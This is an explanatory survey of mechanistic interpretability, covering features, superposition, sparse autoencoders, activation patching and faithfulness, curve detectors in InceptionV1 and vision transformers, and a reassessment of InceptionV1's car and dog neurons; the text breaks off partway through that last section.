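# Circuits and features found in small language and vision models, and how far the findings generalise

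## Features, circuits and how a circuit claim is tested

A trained neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word, using a long list of numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers automatically, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out afterwards by looking for parts of the network whose job a person can state and check. In this field, a *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "a curve at this angle" or "positive sentiment". A *circuit* is a part of the network, made up of components and the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation.

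The programme took its present form when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* to study networks one small piece at a time, as early microscopists studied tissue. They made three claims, which they labelled speculative: features are the basic units of a network, weights connect features into circuits, and analogous features and circuits form in different networks. The first two claims have since led to a collection of worked examples. The third affects how useful those examples are, because a finding about one small model is of limited interest if it holds only for that model.

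Most of the worked cases come from small networks, where a person can still check the steps. The smallest are in *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. One of them has 10 parameters and reports which of two numbers is smaller. The largest is GPT-2 small, a language model with about 120 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Models with billions of parameters matter here mainly as a test of whether a result carries over.

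### Networks as graphs

InceptionV1, the image classifier in which the circuits work began, sorts photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet data set. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the neurons in the previous layer and sets any negative result to zero, an operation called ReLU. The network is convolutional, so a neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image. A connection between two neurons is therefore a small grid of numbers, say five by five. A positive number at the top left of the grid means that the earlier neuron excites the later one when it fires above and to the left of the later neuron's position. The neurons are the nodes of a graph and the grids are its edges, and researchers can sometimes read an algorithm directly from the grids.

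Language models such as GPT-2 small are transformers. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a vector of several hundred numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description that later circuit work has largely adopted. Each token has a running vector, the *residual stream*, and every part of the network reads from it and adds its own output to it. *Attention heads* move information: a head selects earlier tokens, takes something from their residual streams and adds it to the stream of the current token. An *MLP block*, a small feed-forward network made of neurons, then computes on the current token alone. With x for a token's stream as it enters a layer, the layer does this:

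x′ = x + (sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

x″ enters the next layer. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next.

The final value of the residual stream is the token's starting vector plus everything the heads and MLP blocks have added, so any part can affect any later part, however many layers lie between them. The graph of a transformer therefore has an edge from each part to every part downstream. A circuit for a task is a subgraph that runs from the inputs to the logits. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small and look for circuits that contain only 1–2% of them.

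An edge in an InceptionV1 circuit is a grid of weights that is the same for every picture, whereas an edge in a transformer circuit represents information flowing between two parts of the model on particular prompts. Researchers usually establish the transformer edges by experimenting on those prompts, so any claim about how far the circuit generalises has to take that data set into account.

### Features as directions

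In the simplest case, one neuron represents one feature, and the neuron's activation (its output) measures how strongly the feature is present. More generally, a feature corresponds to a *direction*, a vector in the space of a layer's activations whose dot product with the current activations gives the feature's strength. A single neuron corresponds to a direction along one axis. The general definition is necessary for the residual stream because its axes have no special status. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's outputs unchanged.

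The word "feature" is widely used, but its definition is not fully settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. They found "any function of the input" too broad because it includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat plus car. They also rejected "any property that humans understand" as too narrow, since a network may detect something nobody has thought of yet. They settled loosely on a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

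Many neurons do not correspond to a single feature. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things, like the one in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars, is *polysemantic*. Such neurons make circuits hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the connection between them represents 25 relations that nobody can consider separately.

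The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at exact right angles, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a toy network that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

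Superposition causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers as 0.31 along each neighbouring direction, even when the neighbouring features are absent. A threshold followed by a ReLU can filter out such small false readings if few features are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the condition as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. Researchers disagree about how much of the mixing in real neurons is due to superposition.

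If superposition does hold, the features exist but single neurons do not show them, and one has to find the directions some other way. The common tool is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on models including Pythia-70M, a research model whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. For an activation x, their SAE computes coefficients c = ReLU(Mx + b) and a reconstruction x̂ = Mᵀc, where the rows of M are the dictionary directions. Training minimises

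‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sum of the coefficients, which penalises the use of many directions at once, and α sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The objective does not measure whether a direction is meaningful to humans, so researchers judge afterwards whether the texts on which it is active have anything in common. The reconstruction is also incomplete. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) gave their SAEs for Pythia-70M 64 times as many directions as the model has dimensions, and still left 1–15% of the variance unexplained. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed a variant called a *transcoder*, which learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input so that it can replace the block.

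### Testing a circuit: a made-up example

Suppose a small language model is given the prompt "The dogs near the gate" and assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is" as the next word. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the standard procedure for finding which parts of the model produce this difference. The procedure requires a second prompt that differs only in the property under study, and here that could be "The dog near the gate". The plural prompt is the *clean* input and the singular one is the *corrupted* input.

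The measure is the *logit difference*, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Suppose the clean prompt gives logits of 14 and 11, a difference of +3, and the corrupted prompt gives 11 and 13, a difference of −2. If part of the model raises both logits equally, making either verb more likely, the subtraction cancels its effect. Logits are also more suitable than probabilities because contributions to the residual stream add up almost linearly in the logits, whereas the same change in a logit can change a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

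*Ablation* is the crudest test. For example, an attention head, head A, may seem to carry the subject's grammatical number from "dogs" to "gate". A researcher sets its output to zero on the clean prompt, lets the rest of the model run, and sees the logit difference drop from +3 to +1. Head A therefore matters, but later parts of the model may never have received a zero there during training, which may account for some of the drop. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts disrupts the model less. Neither version shows *what* the head contributed, which could be that the subject is plural or only that the sentence has a subject.

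In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt, stores head A's output, then runs the clean prompt with the stored output inserted at head A. The prompts differ only in singular versus plural, so that difference must account for any change in the result. If the logit difference falls from +3 to +0.5, swapping this output has removed 2.5 of the 5 points that separate the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda call this *noising*, and it tests whether a part is *necessary* to maintain the behaviour. *Denoising* puts head A's clean output into the corrupted run and tests whether that is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour.

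Suppose denoising raises the logit difference only from −2 to −1. The two results are compatible, because a later MLP block may push towards "are" only when head A and some head B both carry a plural signal. Spoiling either head then breaks the effect, and restoring only one does not bring it back. If the two heads are redundant, spoiling one changes little and restoring one is enough. A researcher can also test a single edge of the graph by letting the patched value reach only one later part (*path patching*). These experiments cover only the prompts that the researcher chose, and *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves for idealised cases that patching one site at a time misses some interactions between sites.

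Patching every edge of GPT-2 small would take tens of thousands of runs for each prompt pair. *Attribution patching* is a shortcut based on the gradient, the slope of the metric as an activation changes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, derive it as a first-order Taylor expansion, in which a is a part's activation and m is the metric:

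effect ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a

Suppose head A's output has two dimensions and is (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (−1, 1) on the corrupted one. Suppose also that the gradient on the clean run is (0.8, 0.3). The activation changes by (−3, 0), so the estimated effect is −3 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.3 = −2.4, compared with a true effect of −2.5. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute this estimate for every edge.

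Gradient-based estimates of patching effects can be inaccurate in real networks. In one small model, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between the estimates and the true effects (R² = 0.27), although their method recovered known circuits well overall. The estimate also misses even a large effect if the gradient is zero at the clean input. Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over several points (five in their experiments) on the line between the corrupted and the clean input.

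All these scores concern one part or edge at a time. The standard test of a whole circuit is *faithfulness*: keep the circuit, replace the activations of everything outside it, and see how much of the behaviour survives. Marks and colleagues write it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the metric for the full model, m(C) the metric with only the circuit C intact, and m(∅) the metric with nothing intact. In the example, with corrupted activations as the replacement, m(M) is +3 and m(∅) is −2. If head A, head B and one MLP block reach +2.5 on their own, their faithfulness is 4.5 / 5, or 0.9. The choice of replacement is part of the result: Hanna and colleagues insert corrupted activations, while Marks and colleagues insert averages.

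A faithfulness of 0.9 does not mean that the behaviour is 90% understood. Some heads make the right answer less likely, so a circuit that omits them can look better than it is and even score above 1. High faithfulness also shows only that the circuit is sufficient to produce the behaviour. The circuit is necessary only if removing it impairs the behaviour, and removal may have little effect if the model has a second route to the same answer. Marks and colleagues test for necessity by computing the faithfulness of everything except the circuit, which should be near zero.

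### What "does it generalise?" can mean

A verb-agreement circuit that passed every one of these tests could still fail to generalise in at least four senses.

A circuit claim tested on some inputs might not hold for other inputs of the same task. The heads that matter for "The dogs near the gate" may have little effect on "The dogs that the man likes", though the same grammatical rule applies. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call a circuit *consistent* if most of the same parts recur from example to example. If they don't, a circuit pooled over many examples describes the task poorly.

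A head that does the same job across many tasks is a general-purpose component and worth knowing about. But if the supposed circuit for verb agreement appears just as strongly for addition, it explains little about either task. Li and Subramani therefore also ask for *specificity*, which they measure by how much more performance on a task drops when its own circuit is ablated than when another task's circuit is.

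Researchers can also test whether a circuit found in one trained model appears in others. The mildest test changes only the random seed, which gives the same architecture and data different starting weights. Changing the model's size or architecture is a more demanding test. Finally, researchers can look for the circuit at other stages of training, since it may have formed late or replaced an earlier mechanism that produced the same behaviour. They do this using checkpoints, the copies of a network that its developers save during training.

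In 2020, Olah and colleagues stated the universality hypothesis, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They called their evidence anecdotal. It consisted mainly of two families of low-level features, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors (which fire where fine texture meets a smooth area). They had seen both families in four image classifiers of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50).

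They also said that better evidence would require characterising a feature closely in one network, finding the same feature in others, and showing that the same structure of weights produces it there. Correlated neurons in two networks are not enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies fire on many of the same pictures while computing different things. If the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features and use it across models. If it were mostly false, they would have to pick a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year.

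## Curve detectors in InceptionV1 and later vision models

Curve detectors are neurons that fire when a line or boundary in an image bends in a particular direction. A family of them formed in the early layers of InceptionV1, even though the network was trained only to sort photographs into categories. They are probably the best-understood neurons in the network.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose to study these neurons partly to settle a disagreement about what individual neurons detect. Most researchers accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that any neuron really detects ears or faces. Curves are between edges and faces in complexity. They are also easy to draw artificially, and the neurons that detect them are close enough to the pixels that a person can follow every connection back to the input. The team expected the work to take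 a week, but it took months.

The main family has ten neurons in the network's fifth layer, called mixed3b or 3b. Each responds most strongly to curves of one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Orientation is measured over the full 360 degrees because a curve, unlike a straight line, looks different after a half-turn.

### What makes the neurons fire

*Feature visualisation* starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts the pixels to make a chosen neuron fire as strongly as possible. For the curve neurons, this always produced a curve, even when Cammarata and colleagues added a term that rewards variety among the images. Because the procedure adds only what raises the activation, the result is evidence that curves cause these neurons to fire. But it covers only the strongest responses, and a neuron could respond to something quite different at ordinary strengths.

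To study ordinary activation strengths, the team used real photographs and one neuron, 3b:379, which fires in 11% of cases. The photographs that activated it most strongly contained clear curves in its preferred orientation. Curves that were too flat or slightly rotated activated it less. Straight lines left the neuron near its threshold, and curves more than 45 degrees away from its preferred orientation inhibited it most.

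Many of the pictures that strongly activated the neuron showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to find how much each earlier neuron contributed. A visualisation of these contributions showed curves, including faint ones that the person labelling the pictures had missed.

Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations. Almost all the photographs that strongly activated the neuron contained curves, but such strong activations are very rare, and most of the photographs that activated it weakly had no curve that Cammarata noticed. When each activation level was weighted by how much it adds to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. That is plausible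 given the faint curves, but it rests on one neuron and one labeller, so the photographs are weaker evidence than the drawn stimuli.

The researchers used drawn curves to vary one property at a time. Some simple drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference. Straight edges produced a partial response in a narrow range of orientations, which makes sense if a straight edge counts as a curve of infinite radius.

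Cammarata and colleagues used drawings of angles to test whether the neurons respond to any shape with the right orientation. An angle excited a neuron when one of its two sides lined up with part of the neuron's preferred curve, and most when the two sides together came closest to that curve. When the researchers rounded the corner in steps, the response rose at each step. The same drawings also showed a weakness in the neurons, whose activation could shift by several standard deviations after barely visible changes in orientation or radius.

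In the last test, of tuning by angle, the team rotated pictures that excited one curve neuron. As the pictures turned, that neuron's response fell and the response of the neuron tuned to the next orientation rose, so the ten neurons detect the same kind of curve at different orientations. Together they cover most of the circle, with two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. "Double curve" neurons, each of which responds to two quite different orientations, cover some of the missing range.

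The two layers before 3b also contain cruder curve detectors. Many of these respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, which the team calls *echoes*, and the 3b neurons lack them. One layer after 3b, curve detection begins to merge with object detection. Neuron 4a:406 fires for the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, though at first it looks like an upward curve detector with odd side responses.

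### How the weights assemble a curve

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors up from *Gabor filters*, small edge detectors that form in the first layer of nearly every vision network. Later layers combine edges and colour contrasts into lines, then lines into short or crude curves, and finally lines and crude curves into the curve detectors in layer 3b.

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows how line detectors use colour. A horizontal line detector has positive weights from units that detect one colour above and another below, whatever the two colours are, and negative weights from units that detect a change of colour from left to right. It therefore responds more strongly to a line with different colours on its two sides than to a line across a uniform surface, and a change of colour along the line weakens its response.

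In the step from early to late curves, a 3b neuron that detects arches is connected to the early arch detector by a five-by-five grid of weights. The positive weights form an arch, with small negative or zero weights around them. The early detector adds to the late neuron's input when it fires at any point along this arch, so the late neuron sums evidence for short pieces of curve laid end to end. The grid from the early bowl detector has negative weights along the arch. When an early detector's orientation differs only slightly from the late one's, the positive weights are often larger on the side where the two curves match better.

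Every other neuron in the family repeats this arrangement at its own angle. Write T for a rotation that takes each curve detector to a turned copy, and W(a→b) for the weights from early neuron a to late neuron b. Then, approximately,

W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b))

with the grid itself turned by the same angle. Olah and colleagues call this *equivariance*. Rotating the image amounts to swapping the neurons round, and the weights depend only on the angle between two detectors. Anyone who understands one curve neuron therefore understands most of the other nine. The researchers illustrate the pattern with four detectors spaced 90 degrees apart, which they picked for their clean weights, so the rest of the family is presumably untidier.

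Neurons in later layers combine the curves into circles and spirals. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) gives some independent support for this. Its experiments started from a neuron that detects concentric circles and kept only the connections needed to preserve its response to selected pictures. The reduced circuit still responded to arcs of different sizes but lost sensitivity to arcs at some rotations, as one would expect if the circle detector is made of separable arc detectors.

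The account so far makes two simplifications. The five-by-five grids are products of two successive sets of weights in InceptionV1, and multiplying them ignores the ReLU in between. The account also leaves out a long tail of small weights whose role nobody has worked out. Reading an algorithm from the large weights does not show that the small ones can be ignored.

### Setting the weights by hand

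In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account directly by writing the weights for an artificial network that follows the steps above, without copying any values from InceptionV1. When they showed both networks drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, the artificial neurons' responses approximated those of the neurons in InceptionV1.

The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, according to *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Nanda reports that the researchers also replaced the original neurons in InceptionV1 with the hand-made ones and "(mostly)" recovered its performance, but gives no exact figure. The list includes the questions of how much of the performance a hand-coded version can recover and whether it can handle colour.

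The comparison on drawn curves is still strong evidence for the stated algorithm. It shows that the algorithm is *sufficient* to produce the neurons' tuning to angle and radius, and an algorithm based on a wrong reading of the weights would be unlikely to do this. It doesn't show how much more the real neurons do on photographs, where texture and colour vary and the long tail of small weights may contribute. Nobody has given the algorithm a faithfulness score.

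### Curves that the neurons missed

All of this work treated single neurons as the units of analysis. The gaps in the range of curve orientations were puzzling, because there is no obvious reason why a network that uses curves to recognise objects would detect some orientations and not others. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing orientations with sparse autoencoders, which can find features spread over several neurons.

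Gorton trained SAEs on the first five layers and repeated the tests with drawn curves. Some of the SAE features in 3b closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded just as selectively to orientations in the gaps between the neurons' preferred orientations. The network represented those curves in combinations of neurons that looked uninteresting individually.

The SAE also split one of the double curve neurons, 3b:359, mainly into a left curve feature, a right curve feature and a leftover double curve feature. Gorton suspected that the leftover feature was an SAE error, and trained two more SAEs with a heavier penalty on using many features at once. The double curve feature's maximum activation fell and those of the single curve features rose. This fits the suspicion, but a heavier penalty changes what any SAE finds, so the trend does not prove that the network itself represents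 the two curves separately. Gorton presents all these results as examples, not as a systematic survey.

After its first three layers, InceptionV1 splits into parallel branches with different filter sizes, which rejoin at the end of each layer. According to a summary in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, Voss and colleagues reported in *Branch Specialization* (2021) that all 30 curve-related features in layer 3b lie in one of its four branches. That branch uses five-by-five filters. Voss and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop during training draws related features together.

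Gorton at first relied on this concentration and trained the 3b SAE on the five-by-five branch alone. In a later SAE trained on all the branches, curve features were still among the most concentrated, but even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the five-by-five branch. Many other features were spread across branches, and an SAE trained on one branch will miss some of them.

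### One circle, cut into pieces

Gorton's SAE has more curve features than InceptionV1 has curve neurons, and a larger SAE would presumably have more still. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, argue that the question of how many curve features the network really contains is badly posed. On their account, it has a single curve feature that varies by angle, and the neurons and SAE features each capture part of it.

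An ordinary SAE gives each feature one direction and one number, its strength. Something that varies continuously, such as an angle, does not fit that format, so the SAE spends a separate direction on each small range of angles. Fel and colleagues replace the single directions with *blocks*, each containing several. For an activation x, their *block-sparse featurizer* computes a short vector of coordinates z_g for each block g, keeps the k blocks whose vectors are longest, and reconstructs

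x̂ = Σ z_g D_g

where the rows of D_g are the block's directions and the sum runs over the k blocks that remain. The length of z_g measures how strongly the concept is present. Where z_g points within the block gives the version of the concept, here the angle of the curve.

The first test of the method used artificial data made by adding together known shapes such as circles, spheres and tori. The block-sparse featurizers recovered 93–97% of the variance of each shape. A standard SAE recovered only about 53%, because it split each shape across many features. Since an SAE can split a single shape in this way, the number of curve features it finds in InceptionV1 is poor evidence that the network has that many.

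On InceptionV1, one block stayed active for curves of every orientation. The researchers had given it 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs, to see how many it would use. They rotated a drawn curve through every angle θ and recorded the block's contribution m(θ) to the reconstruction. Because θ returns to its starting point after 360 degrees, m(θ) traces a closed loop, which one can write as a sum of waves:

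m(θ) = m₀ + Σ (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ), for ω = 1, 2, 3, …

Here m₀, a_ω and b_ω are fixed vectors, and wave ω completes ω full cycles each time the curve turns once. The first wave, or *harmonic*, accounted for 59% of the variance, the second for 18% and the third for 12%. Any loop can be decomposed this way, so the concentration of variance in the first three harmonics is meaningful only when compared with a baseline. Fel and colleagues ran a random baseline and describe their result as far from it.

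The higher harmonics make narrow tuning possible. Each neuron is one coordinate of the activation vector, so its response to a rotating curve is roughly a sum of these waves. A neuron with only the cos θ term would be positive for curves up to 90 degrees away on either side. The sum cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ peaks at 3 when θ is 0, falls to 0 at 45 degrees, and stays close to or below zero elsewhere. After a ReLU, this gives a single narrow bump, like those of the curve neurons in 3b.

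The second harmonic takes the same value at θ and at θ + 180 degrees, so a neuron that depends mainly on it cannot distinguish an arch from a bowl. Fel and colleagues use this to explain why, in the 2020 work on equivariance, some families of neurons wrap round after 180 degrees instead of 360. Olah and colleagues had attributed this to symmetry, and the two explanations are compatible because an arch and a bowl share a horizontal tangent line. Adding the first and second harmonics would also produce echoes, which are weaker peaks opposite the main one. For example, cos θ + 2 cos 2θ equals 3 at 0 degrees and has a smaller peak of 1 at 180.

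If this is right, the ten neurons sample a continuous circle at ten points, and the repeated weight pattern is one rule, applied at ten angles, for turning an early circle of orientations into a later one. The earlier findings about the neurons still hold, but they divide the network's feature into arbitrary pieces. The block describes the layer's activations better. Finding out whether later layers use the circle as a whole or only particular arcs would require interventions on the circle. Fel and colleagues point to a similar Fourier structure in language models that do modular addition.

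### Other convolutional networks

Olah and colleagues based their universality hypothesis on four classifiers, but they also saw a couple of the same low-level features in InceptionV3 and in networks trained on Places365. Places365 is a data set of scenes, whereas ImageNet contains mostly objects. They compared the features by eye, generating feature visualisations in each network and recognising the same kinds of picture.

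Inspection is better evidence here than it would be for a dog detector, because the resemblance between models extends to details that nobody would predict. Curve detectors in InceptionV1 respond slightly to short lines that stick out at right angles from the curve, an effect that Cammarata and colleagues call *combing*. Combing also appears in curve detectors from many other models, including models trained on Places365. Cammarata and colleagues offer several explanations, such as the spokes of wheels or a convenient shortcut in the weights, but favour none.

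As another check, Olah and colleagues trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 whose architecture forced half of the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. They described its accuracy as abysmal, since they had made no effort to tune it, but it still learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve detectors, boundary detectors and oriented fur detectors in the same layer. InceptionV1 had learned through training roughly the same pattern of rotated copies that the other model's architecture imposed.

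VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, also has oriented edge detectors, but someone who browses for good examples would overestimate how typical they are. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) tested how well single neurons in VGG-16 could tell edges of a given angle from noise. No neuron in the second layer was good at this. From the third layer on, the best neuron for most angles reached at least 90% accuracy, but only 18% of neurons overall reached 75%, and many had no preferred orientation. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers set each neuron's threshold on the test data.

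None of this work compares weights, so it does not show that the same *circuit* recurs. For convolutional networks, the evidence is that researchers found similar features, and they judged the similarity mostly by eye.

### Vision transformers and CLIP

Vision transformers differ much more from InceptionV1 than VGG19 does. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a language model processes tokens. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream at each layer of three such models. These were ViT, trained on labelled images; CLIP, trained to match images with captions; and DINOv2, trained on images without labels. The researchers then described 200 features per layer by hand, 6,600 in all.

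The second layer of ViT contains curve detectors. In the same tuning test with rotated curves, each feature fires at its own angle and together they cover the full circle, as in InceptionV1. Other features have no close counterpart in InceptionV1. Some mark a position in the image, such as a particular row or column of patches. One early feature detects L-shaped corners that align with the patch grid but misses the same corners when they straddle several patches. Convolutional networks have much less of this problem because they apply the same weights at every position.

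To get from features to circuits, the researchers linked SAE features in neighbouring layers with a version of attribution patching. For an earlier feature u and a later feature d, the estimated importance of the edge is

I(u→d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where m is the quantity to explain and u′ is the median value of u over the data set. Starting from the last layer, they kept the features with the greatest effect on m, then the features in the layer before with the strongest edges to those, and so on back to the input.

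This gave a curve circuit when m was set to the activation of one third-layer feature for upward arches. Colour contrast features feed a line detector, line detectors feed a simpler curve detector, and the line and simpler curve detectors together feed the arch detector. InceptionV1 has the same order, despite its very different architecture. This is the best evidence so far that curve circuits recur across networks, as well as the curve detectors they produce.

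The ViT circuit is much less detailed than the InceptionV1 circuit. The researchers acknowledge that their method averages each feature over all the patches and skips the attention heads and MLP blocks. The InceptionV1 circuit was convincing because its positive weights were laid out along an arch, so each piece of line has to be in the right place. The ViT circuit shows that line features contribute to the curve feature, but not how the model detects that the lines are arranged in a curve. Attention is presumably responsible, since only attention moves information between patches.

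The researchers did measure faithfulness, for circuits that explain the model's classification of 1,500 ImageNet pictures. Each score averages over circuits of different sizes.

| Parts in the circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen SAE features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Best circuit of neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Best circuit of SAE features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

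Features outperform neurons by a large margin in all three models, and by the largest in CLIP. Without a correction for noisy gradients, the score for the feature circuits in ViT drops to 74.2%. The test of necessity is less informative, because removing randomly chosen features from ViT destroyed 78.1% of the behaviour, compared with 99.6% for the chosen features.

A circuit found this way can hold beyond the picture it came from, as one intervention on ViT shows. ViT associates freight cars with graffiti, and the circuit for a single picture of a freight car included a graffiti feature. The researchers removed features like this, each identified from one picture, in seven classes with known false associations. The model's score for telling real members of a class from pictures that contained only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. A method that analyses the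 whole training set for each class reached 0.917. Removing the features lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

There are 6,600 described features, but people have examined only a handful of circuits from start to finish. These include circuits for arches, the left side of an object, and Granny Smith apples. In the apple circuit, features for green and features for roundness combine into a feature for the apple. The left-side circuit contains an error term, which is the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct.

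Work on newer models has so far mainly identified more features. Fel and colleagues applied block-sparse featurizers to DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, and found that a typical concept occupies two to four dimensions. One block tracks how brightly lit a scene is. They tested it on twelve computer-generated objects while moving an artificial sun, and the length of the block's vector followed the true brightness.

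CLIP became known for neurons that respond to an idea in several forms. Nanda gives the example of one that fires both for pictures of Donald Trump and for MAGA hats, and lists rigorously reverse engineering any circuit in CLIP as an open problem. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) partly addresses this problem by describing circuits of features for abstract concepts. The researchers kept only a circuit's features, disrupted everything else with noise, and then restored other features in order of activation strength. The model recovered half of its original output score at a retention level of 3%, and 98% at a level of 4%. Three control conditions stayed below 25% at the same level, and when the researchers replaced the circuit with a random one of equal size, restoring other features hardly helped. Other strongly active features therefore cannot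 replace those in the circuit. But the rise from half to 98% came from features outside the circuit, so the circuit they identified leaves out parts that the model needs.

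## Are single neurons readable? The car, cat and dog neurons of InceptionV1

The curve neurons are in an early layer of InceptionV1. Researchers found single neurons in deeper layers much harder to understand, and could identify a function for almost none in the last layer. Two examples from the deeper layers, both from *Zoom In* (2020), helped persuade the field that single neurons are the wrong thing to study. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread both examples.

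### Why the examples looked like superposition

The best-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55, which fires strongly for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation produced cat eyes and whiskers as well as shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that the neuron detects a subtle feature shared by cats and cars.

The other example is a circuit. A neuron in a middle layer detects cars by responding to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. This neuron excites a set of neurons in the next layer that seem to detect dogs, where one would expect another car detector.

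Superposition offered a reason. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place in a photograph, so the network could store "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons and save itself a neuron. Suppose there are four dog neurons, each for a different kind of dog. A dog raises one of them to 2, and a car raises all four to 1. A later neuron can then recover the car by computing

ReLU(d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ − 3)

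which is 1 for a car and 0 for a dog. Each dog neuron looks polysemantic, but the network has lost no information.

If networks use superposition, the features that share a neuron have nothing in common except that they don't interfere with each other. Many other combinations would have worked almost as well, so knowing what a neuron responds to reveals very little about the computation. Researchers would have to separate the features before they could study it. Elhage and colleagues suggested either training networks without superposition or decomposing the activations of ordinary networks into a larger set of directions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do the second, and the features they find largely replaced neurons as the unit of study.

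Early measurements on language models also suggested that most single neurons are hard to interpret. Cammarata recalls that when Anthropic's researchers rated the neurons of a one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

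However, a polysemantic neuron is not in itself evidence of superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Superposition requires more features than dimensions. If a layer of two neurons represents two features at 45 degrees to the axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though there is a dimension for each. The cat-and-car neuron therefore showed only that one neuron can respond to unrelated features. The car circuit mattered more for the theory, because it seemed to show the network spreading a clean feature across unrelated neurons.

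### A second look at the cat, the car and the dogs

Cammarata found the car circuit with Chris Olah in 2019. According to the essay, it was the only circuit of its kind that Cammarata ever saw, and nobody has published another since. Its main flaw as evidence is that nothing reads the combination. In the made-up example, no neuron adds up d₁ to d₄ to recover the car, so spreading the car over the dog neurons stores nothing.

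The essay instead treats the circuit as ordinary generalisation. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade report on the essay, Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace gradients through the circuit and ablate connections. They concluded that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object faces the camera squarely, with its left and right sides symmetrical. The front of a car fits that description as well as a dog's face does. ImageNet has many more pictures of dogs than of cars, so feature visualisation kept producing dogs.

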